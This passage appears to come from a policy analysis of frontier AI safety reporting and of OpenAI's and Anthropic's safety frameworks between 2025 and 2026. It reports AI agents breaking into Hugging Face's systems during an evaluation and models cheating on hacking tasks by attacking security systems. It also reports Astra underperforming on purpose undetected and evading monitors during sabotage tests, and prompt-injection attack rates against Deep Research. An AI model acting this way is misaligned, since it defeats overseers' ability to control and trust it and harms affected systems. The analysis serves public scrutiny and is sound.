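The activist group PauseAI UK organised the letter and published it on 29 August 2025. The online version, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now lists 63 signatories, including former defence secretary Des Browne and members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories called the model's release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They rejected the defence that the model was "experimental", arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed.

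The signatories asked Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, to adopt that definition of deployment. They also wanted a timetable for safety reports on all future models and, for each release, the names of the agencies and outside groups involved and the dates of their tests. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures, so the number of signatories is better evidence of the campaign's reach than of how many politicians had examined Google's documents.

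A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google did not cite the "experimental" label this time. It named three of the outside groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute only after the release on 25 March.

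That admission is compatible with the Seoul text but still damaging. An institute that receives a model only after its public release can find problems but cannot influence the decision to launch. Nolan and Kahn note that Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate, but they do not report whether it did so before their release. If it did, its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a step back from its own practice.

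### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web for many minutes at a time and writes up what it finds. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) offered it first to subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan. Five days after the launch, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) promised a safety report "before we expand access". OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February. The programmer and blogger Willison noted in *Deep research System Card* (2025) that subscribers on cheaper plans, such as the $20-a-month Plus plan, began to get the tool that day.

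OpenAI therefore only just kept to the schedule it had announced. It published no report for the first 23 days of use (TIME counts 22), but the users in that period were a small group paying a high price. OpenAI says in the card that it completed rigorous safety tests before the launch and used the time before the wider release for more probing by people and automated tools. Outsiders cannot check whether the tests before the launch were rigorous, but the later tests were clearly additional work.

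The card covers risks that the first subscribers had reason to know about. Deep Research reads web pages that strangers control, so an attacker can hide instructions for the tool in a page, which is called prompt injection. In one test with images, these attacks changed a location in the tool's answer 18.5% of the time before OpenAI added protections and 2.6% afterwards. OpenAI warned that real attacks would sometimes be more advanced than the ones it tested. The card also describes an outside tester using the tool to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

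OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had found some risks, though none serious enough to block release.

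OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, though it published one for o3 and o4-mini the same week. The wording of the White House commitments gave OpenAI a defence, since GPT-4.1 was less powerful than the company's best model. The argument has some force for dangerous capabilities, because a weaker model is less likely to cross a threshold that stronger ones have stayed below. It has much less force for everyday safety, because how often a model invents facts or complies with harmful requests depends on its own training, so a report on o3 does not show how GPT-4.1 behaves.

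xAI's Grok 4 came out in July 2025. TIME, writing at the end of August, found no safety report for it. This is an observation at a single date, and xAI may have published a report afterwards or somewhere the magazine did not look. Of the two sets of commitments, xAI had publicly signed only the Seoul one, so a missing report fell short of that one alone. It is not evidence of retreat without an earlier xAI habit of publishing reports to compare it with.

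| System | Released | First safety report | Delay | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2024 | About three months | None known |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Report would precede wider access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, with dangerous-capability results on 28 April | 22 days, then 34 days | "Experimental" release |
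| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No report | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August, according to TIME | At least 29 days | None known |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | None | Not needed |

Meta published its Llama 4 report in April 2025 without a comparable delay, but the report was about as short as Google's first card, and AI safety researchers criticised it for the same lack of detail.

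### How quickly companies had reported before

OpenAI's February 2025 update lists the system cards the company had published since signing the White House commitments. They cover the image generator DALL·E 3, GPT-4's vision features, GPT-4o in August 2024, o1 and the video generator Sora in December 2024, and the web-browsing agent Operator in January 2025. The cards for o1, Sora and Operator appeared in the month of launch. The card for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, appeared about three months after the model became available in May.

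OpenAI's delay in publishing the safety report for GPT-4o was nearly four times as long as its delay for Deep Research. It released GPT-4o six months before the 2024 election, while Biden's officials were still preparing their reporting rule, so its late reporting in early 2025 was not new.

A late safety report does not necessarily mean late testing. In a submission to the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers, included in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said that outside testers had worked with versions of GPT-4o for several months before its deployment. If that account is accurate, the delay was in writing and publishing the report. That is a less serious failure than launching an untested model, but outsiders could not tell which had happened until the report came out.

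Whether a gap in 2025 was a change of habit for Google, Anthropic or xAI depends on each company's own publication dates from 2023 and 2024, not on OpenAI's. Google had written a technical report of at least 86 pages for Gemini 1.5, and the Gemini 2.5 card of April 2025 refers readers to pages in it. That card was far shorter than the earlier report, but Google may also have been slow to publish the Gemini 1.5 report. The June report restored some of the length.

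### Reporting after the lapses

OpenAI's lapse was short. By late August 2025, TIME contrasted Deep Research with "GPT-5 and other recent launches", which had come with reports on the same day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, covers the agent that combined Deep Research with Operator. In May 2025, the company had also opened a web page with continuing test results on invented facts, harmful content and attempts to defeat its models' safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* explains that system cards describe a model only at launch, while the page is meant to carry updates. The page could partly make up for a missing card if OpenAI includes that model and keeps the results current.

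OpenAI's safety reporting appears to have broadened further in 2026. The policy-tracking site ConductAtlas holds a copy of the GPT-5.5 system card page, dated 23 April 2026. OpenAI extended the card a day later to describe the safeguards for offering the model to software developers. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed cards for specialised products and addenda for interim updates, such as GPT-6.1 Terra and an October revision of GPT-6 Luna. In April 2025, by contrast, the company had decided that a model more capable than GPT-4o needed no report.

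The list shows that documents exist, but not that they were published on time. Most entries have no date, and an addendum can be a few paragraphs or a full set of tests. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It concludes that such reports have become part of how companies answer to the public for their models, but that the evidence most critical to release decisions can remain inside the company.

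Google acted on at least one of the lawmakers' demands. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers of its models, including Gemini 3, then its most capable. It had given TIME the same three names in August for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Publishing the names without being asked by a reporter is closer to the disclosure described in the Seoul text. The publication does not give the test dates, which the lawmakers had also requested and which would show whether outsiders had access to the model before its public release.

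### Previews, product speed and the lifted threat

Google's explanation that the model was only experimental does not fit its own documents well. The company called the March model "Experimental" at release, "Preview" in the April card and "Experimental" again in a footnote to the May card. The benchmark scores in the April card were March results from the March model, so Google had them at launch and was not waiting for a finished product. It also published the card while the model was still in preview, earlier than Doshi's rule required.

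OpenAI's releases further weaken the argument that a safety report can wait while a model is in preview. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview with the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, and it also published a card for Operator, another research preview. The argument fits Deep Research better, because OpenAI kept the first group of users small and tied the report's publication to the next stage in advance. Google had no comparable limit once it had opened its model to every free user.

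The push to release products quickly explains more. When Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to those users, it announced on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". A company that publishes the report after the product can launch when it chooses and risks some bad press at most. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that the pressure to be first was "more prevalent than it used to be", and Bankston saw a race to the bottom. Both were outsiders inferring motives from the timing, but their reading matches the competition account's prediction that companies will first drop the safeguards that slow a release.

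The main evidence that the reduced threat of regulation contributed to the lapses of 2025 is that they all came after the revocation. Nolan and Kahn also list the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation among the possible causes. The prospect of binding rules had receded in Britain too. Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, had promised during the 2024 election campaign to "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. In February 2025, according to TIME, reports emerged that the government had delayed its plans for regulation to align more closely with the Trump administration. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so within about a month it had lost two reasons to expect compulsory reporting.

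However, Biden's order required companies to report to the government, not the public, so revoking it could affect publication only indirectly, by making a future law less likely. OpenAI delayed its GPT-4o report before the revocation and had resumed same-day reports by August 2025, when the federal threat was weakest. If it had become lax because it no longer feared federal regulation, it would have had no reason to resume them unless rules elsewhere had replaced that threat. The reduced federal threat therefore explains little about when OpenAI published its reports.

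The cause of Google's lapse is less clear. The receding regulatory threat and competition could explain it equally well, and public attention could explain what Google did next. Fortune was asking about the missing report within eight days of the release, and the first model card appeared a week after the magazine's article. The timing may be coincidence, since Google was moving the model from experimental to preview status at about the same time. The dates of Google's reports on its 2023 and 2024 models would help to narrow down the cause of the lapse. If those reports regularly came out on launch day, something in 2025 must have caused the change, and the withdrawal of the threat becomes a serious candidate alongside faster competition. If they were often weeks late, Google was carrying on as before.

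## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its competitor clause

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy for acting on the test results in its safety reports. OpenAI published the first version on 18 December 2023, seven weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI. It replaced that version on 15 April 2025, twelve weeks after Trump revoked the order, and added a competitor clause.

On 7 February 2025, 18 days after the revocation, OpenAI's update for the Paris summit still described the old rules as current. OpenAI was probably already working on the replacement by then, since the new document is long and detailed, but it may have decided to change the rules only in the following ten weeks.

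### What changed between the two versions

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff rated each model in four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people. They scored each category low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

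The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the top two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

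| Provision | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | Looser |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Neutral |
| Releasing a model with High capability | Only if safeguards bring its score down to medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Neutral |
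| Developing a model with Critical capability | Only if safeguards bring its score down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards, then continue with safeguards in place | Neutral |
| Critical threshold in cybersecurity | New exploits "across all software projects" | New exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter |
| Fine-tuned models | Test versions fine-tuned for misuse | Usually no extra measures if the original model was below High | Looser |
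| Record of safeguards | No separate report | Safeguards Report | Tighter |
| Models that act against instructions inside OpenAI | Evidence of good behaviour needed at critical | Safeguards needed from High, in cybersecurity | Tighter |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside tests when OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Looser |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly | No longer a priority | Looser |
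| Rivals' conduct | No provision | Competitor clause | Looser |

The removal of persuasion attracted the most attention. The 2023 version had a critical level for a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2025 OpenAI decided to track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI therefore no longer assesses this risk before a release.

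Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than a weapons attack. But OpenAI had created a second list, called Research Categories, for risks it cannot yet measure well, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous replication there. If persuasion is hard to measure, that would be a reason to put it on the second list, not to leave it off both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

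OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That explanation is odd for medium, which used to be the highest score a model could have and still be released, although this limit mattered only when a model scored high without safeguards. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that the four levels also gave outsiders a scale for comparing models that were all still safe to release, so dropping two of them was a loss.

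Goldman and Kahn overstated the change when they reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. The old rule already allowed the release of a model with dangerous abilities once safeguards had brought its score down, and suggested restricting access to trusted users as one way to do this. The real change is in how OpenAI decides that the safeguards are good enough. It had planned to repeat the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, but now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses the test questions may still answer them for someone who knows how to get round its refusals.

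Staff now list the ways in which a model could cause severe harm, match safeguards to each, and record how well those safeguards work in a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, as it did under the old version. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* expected OpenAI to publish these reports with each new model. In the framework, however, OpenAI commits only to publishing information about the safeguards, which it may summarise or redact. The method is better than the old one, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the text generally gives no level of assurance that safeguards must reach, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

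Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to how the framework treats fine-tuned models and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In 2023 the company had promised to test versions of a model trained for a particular misuse, to see the worst a determined attacker could get out of it. The 2025 text mentions such training only as an example of what to do if OpenAI releases a model's weights. A footnote adds that fine-tuned versions of a model below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe their capabilities have risen significantly. OpenAI could therefore miss an increase it had no reason to expect. Adler was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and noted that the work "wasn't strictly required".

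The tighter provisions are few but important. AI Lab Watch thought the attention to misaligned models, which pursue something their developers did not intend, was "much better" than the single sentence in the old version. The new cybersecurity threshold is also easier to reach. The 2023 wording might never have applied, because no model is likely to find unknown flaws in every piece of software. A model that finds them in many well-protected systems is quite conceivable, and OpenAI had one 16 months later.

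### The competitor clause and its four conditions

The clause deals with a rival that releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area of capability, on four conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
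- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing it, while legitimate users still have to put up with the refusals. OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards above the rival's level "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that the race to the bottom was "speeding up". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone".

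The conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. Having to acknowledge the change publicly would expose it to criticism, and the last condition stops it from falling below the rival's level. But the least careful company sets that level, so a single reckless release could lower the minimum for every developer with a similar clause.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 5%, and that an OpenAI model with reduced safeguards would add another half a percentage point. Compared with 5%, half a point may not look like a meaningful increase. But if four companies reason this way and each add half a point, together they add two points, which is twice the risk that existed before the rival's release.

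Rivals' models can affect OpenAI's safeguards through a less prominent provision, even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. None of the four conditions applies to that judgment, so OpenAI could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without having to announce it.

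### Reports of shorter safety testing

The new version came out shortly after the press reported that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4, according to a summary in The Decoder. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Slower "deep dives" with outside experts or laboratory studies take place when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. OpenAI says it can now improve its models without as much new training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that keep up.

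Automation can save time without making a test worse, particularly if the test consists of thousands of questions with known answers. It is less useful for finding dangers that nobody thought to write a question about. It is unclear from Heidecke's reply how much of the lost time had gone to each kind of work. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the period in the reports includes almost two years of the Biden administration, and the shorter testing cannot be only a response to the revocation.

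### How OpenAI applied the High level

Under the new rules, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, a month after describing its preparations, and GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High capability model in cybersecurity in February 2026. Both decisions obliged the company to have stronger safeguards before release, though no federal rule required them. OpenAI could have avoided this obligation by concluding that the models fell just short of High.

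The rules worked less well inside the company. The 2025 version requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity, but it does not make clear whether a test run counts as deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

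Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its commercial products would have prevented the attack. If so, it already had the means to stop the agents but did not apply them to that run. Its framework mostly set conditions for releasing models, and this model had not been released.

### Astra and the rules for a Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Astra had built a chain of exploits that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file, and had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

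Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features, though the restriction did not cover the whole model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The 2025 framework never banned the release of Critical models and lists limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard, so releasing a Critical model in this way was not in itself a breach. Whether OpenAI followed its rules depends on three other provisions.

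OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 document describes such measures only for High. On 7 August OpenAI listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model's weights, and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that some training and evaluations met the new requirements while a significant number of workloads remained paused.

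OpenAI's conduct is compatible with the promise if the August list counts as the missing standard, or if the halt applied only from the formal designation in September. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August and published a Critical standard before resuming. The wording allows either reading, and OpenAI acted on the more convenient one.

OpenAI says that Astra met the framework's requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added automatic classifiers as a further layer. It also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to cheat this way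 in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

Other results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are less reassuring. When testers told Astra to deliberately underperform on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, and was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. Under the 2025 framework, the case for a High or Critical model's safeguards must hold up against any ability to undermine them that OpenAI discovers. OpenAI responds that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is generally less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across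 settings".

The system card is much fuller than Google's reports from spring 2025, and OpenAI published it on the day of release. But OpenAI wrote the test, did most of the evaluation and decided that it had passed.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, though it did not promise to. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the Astra warning, it still described an update as future work, and it did not mention a new version in its September release statement. Outsiders would have looked for the Critical standard in the missing update.

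OpenAI does not seem to have used the competitor clause for Astra. The clause requires a public acknowledgement, but in August and September OpenAI instead claimed that Astra met the full standard.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In the same August post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release, and to fit more capable models and the environments they work in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach. The post gives no date for the new version.

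OpenAI has already put some of the new practice into effect. It monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If reviewers cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

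By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's practice at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. That order fits the August plan and addresses the main weakness of the 2025 version, which had given research runs less protection than commercial products.

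### Competition or the lifted threat

The reasons OpenAI gave in April 2025 support competition as the explanation. It cited more frequent releases, a growing number of companies building frontier models, and its own experience. The clause itself is also about rivals. OpenAI did not mention the change of government, but this is only weak evidence that the change had no influence.

The timing fits both accounts. OpenAI published the framework twelve weeks after the revocation, which is about when a company might publish rules that it no longer felt obliged to keep strict. But OpenAI was also three months away from treating a model as High for the first time, and wrote in the new framework that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create meaningful risks of severe harm. Limits that had barely constrained it were about to affect its products, and it would have had this incentive to revise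 its rules in spring 2025 under either president. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models approached them.

OpenAI's choice of risks is mixed evidence that the receding regulatory threat influenced its framework. Persuasion was not among the dangers Biden's order used to define which models companies had to report on, so revoking the order did not remove a reason to track it. Nuclear and radiological weapons were among those dangers, and OpenAI moved them to its research list, which is more consistent with a response to the lifted threat. OpenAI explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risk without access to classified information, but that was also true in 2023.

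The threat of federal regulation alone does not easily explain why OpenAI delayed parts of its most important model and took on a large monitoring burden in 2026, when the federal government was still relying on voluntary oversight. Fear of its own models after a public failure is a more obvious cause. Competition helps explain why the delay was short and why work that met the new controls continued.

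Binding rules elsewhere had some effect by then. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices met California's new AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation, with practices that go beyond the law. When OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, the latest draft of the EU code had just made testing for disinformation voluntary. The new document, written with state and European regulators in mind, includes a similar risk, harmful manipulation, among its risk tiers.

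Competition explains the competitor clause and the faster testing better than the receding threat of federal regulation does. The receding threat may have made the looser rules easier to publish, but their content and timing can be explained without it.

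## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its pause pledge

OpenAI added its competitor clause to a safety framework that stayed in force. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and withdrew its pause pledge, a promise dating from 2023 to stop training and releasing models that it could not make safe. It now promises to stop in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

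The pledge was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, which the company revised eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic mentioned the political climate when explaining its changes, so its account is more direct evidence on whether the reduced threat of regulation mattered.

### The 2023 pledge and its escape clause

Anthropic published the policy on 19 September 2023, two months after it made the White House commitments and six weeks before Biden signed his order. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 safeguards were stricter than ASL-2 safeguards and applied to more capable models. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre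 on AI governance. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill them in later.

The wording of Anthropic's commitment stayed strong for a long time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

The pledge was less absolute than it sounded. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, says the company's policy always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. METR's original proposal allowed a company that had exhausted other ways of stopping reckless rivals to keep scaling up its models, but only if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and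 that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic therefore had a competitor clause of sorts well before OpenAI adopted one, and before Trump won the election. Karnofsky accepts that people still thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

### Revisions before the rewrite

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
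|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause pledge; safeguards grouped by level | New |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between full assessments; a written case replaces fixed tests; new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI-research threshold split in two; one promise about future tests dropped | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
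| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause pledge replaced; Roadmap and Risk Reports introduced | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI-research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated | Mostly neutral |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised | Unclear |
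| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI-research threshold narrowed; redactions must be disclosed; fewer staff guaranteed the unredacted report | Mixed |

Anthropic began loosening the policy while the threat of federal regulation was still growing. It issued version 2.0 three weeks before the 2024 election, when the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule was still pending. The company extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six and stopped promising to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy on a model's answers. It also added requirements, including written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

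Anthropic's log of policy updates still includes its admission from that time that it had broken some of the original rules (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance.

Anthropic published version 2.1 ten weeks after the revocation, and its update log describes the changes as minor clarifications. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. The update log does not mention this. Anthropic argued that its thresholds no longer came in neat steps, which is plausible, but the promise was meant to stop the company from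 reaching a dangerous level before deciding how to recognise it.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. It changed the footnote defining which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a government. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop its most skilled staff from stealing a model.

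Anthropic reasoned that the danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets round a model's refusals, than through theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward because the company lowered the standard just before it had to certify compliance. Karnofsky adds that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. He thinks protection against insiders with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without some of the security work it had done.

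### Switching on ASL-3

The activation in May 2025 is the strongest evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. The company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not shown that they could. Nobody in Washington was asking for the activation, which came four months after Trump revoked Biden's order.

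The safeguards also took considerable effort. Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. According to Karnofsky, many departments had to help fit the classifiers into the company's products, keep them fast, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and persuade the firms that resell Claude to run them too. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its systems as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy, but he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

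In the terms of the earlier model, Anthropic accepted a high running cost c when the threat term pL was small. This implies a large private benefit b, whether from concern about the risk, reputation, or avoiding the embarrassment of breaking its own rule. The case does not show how Anthropic would treat a safeguard that made it lose a lead over its rivals, since Anthropic (2026) says in its post announcing version 3.0 that it implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs".

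### What version 3.0 put in place of the pledge

The next levels would have been far harder to meet. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models crossed the next weapons or AI-research threshold, and that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of models doing so within two years. He saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's post makes the same point by citing a report from the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest security level it defined "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

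Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do, whatever its rivals do, from what it thinks every developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The old policy had combined the two. The new one lists them side by side for each of four capability thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems able to sabotage important work, and automated research.

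For known weapons, the two columns nearly match, because Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. They diverge at the automated-research threshold, where the industry column calls for a strong argument that even users backed by top-tier states could not cause a catastrophe with a model or its stolen weights, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could bypass the rules. In the company column, Anthropic promises to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its red-teaming. The company could do all of this without achieving the safety that the industry column describes. Anthropic says that, acting alone, it "cannot commit" to the industry column.

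The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated goals for the company column. Anthropic describes them as targets it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed another on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of succeeding when it set that goal, so the target was a real test, although Anthropic also judged the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October edition of the Roadmap adds plans for a policy on how fast AI development should go.

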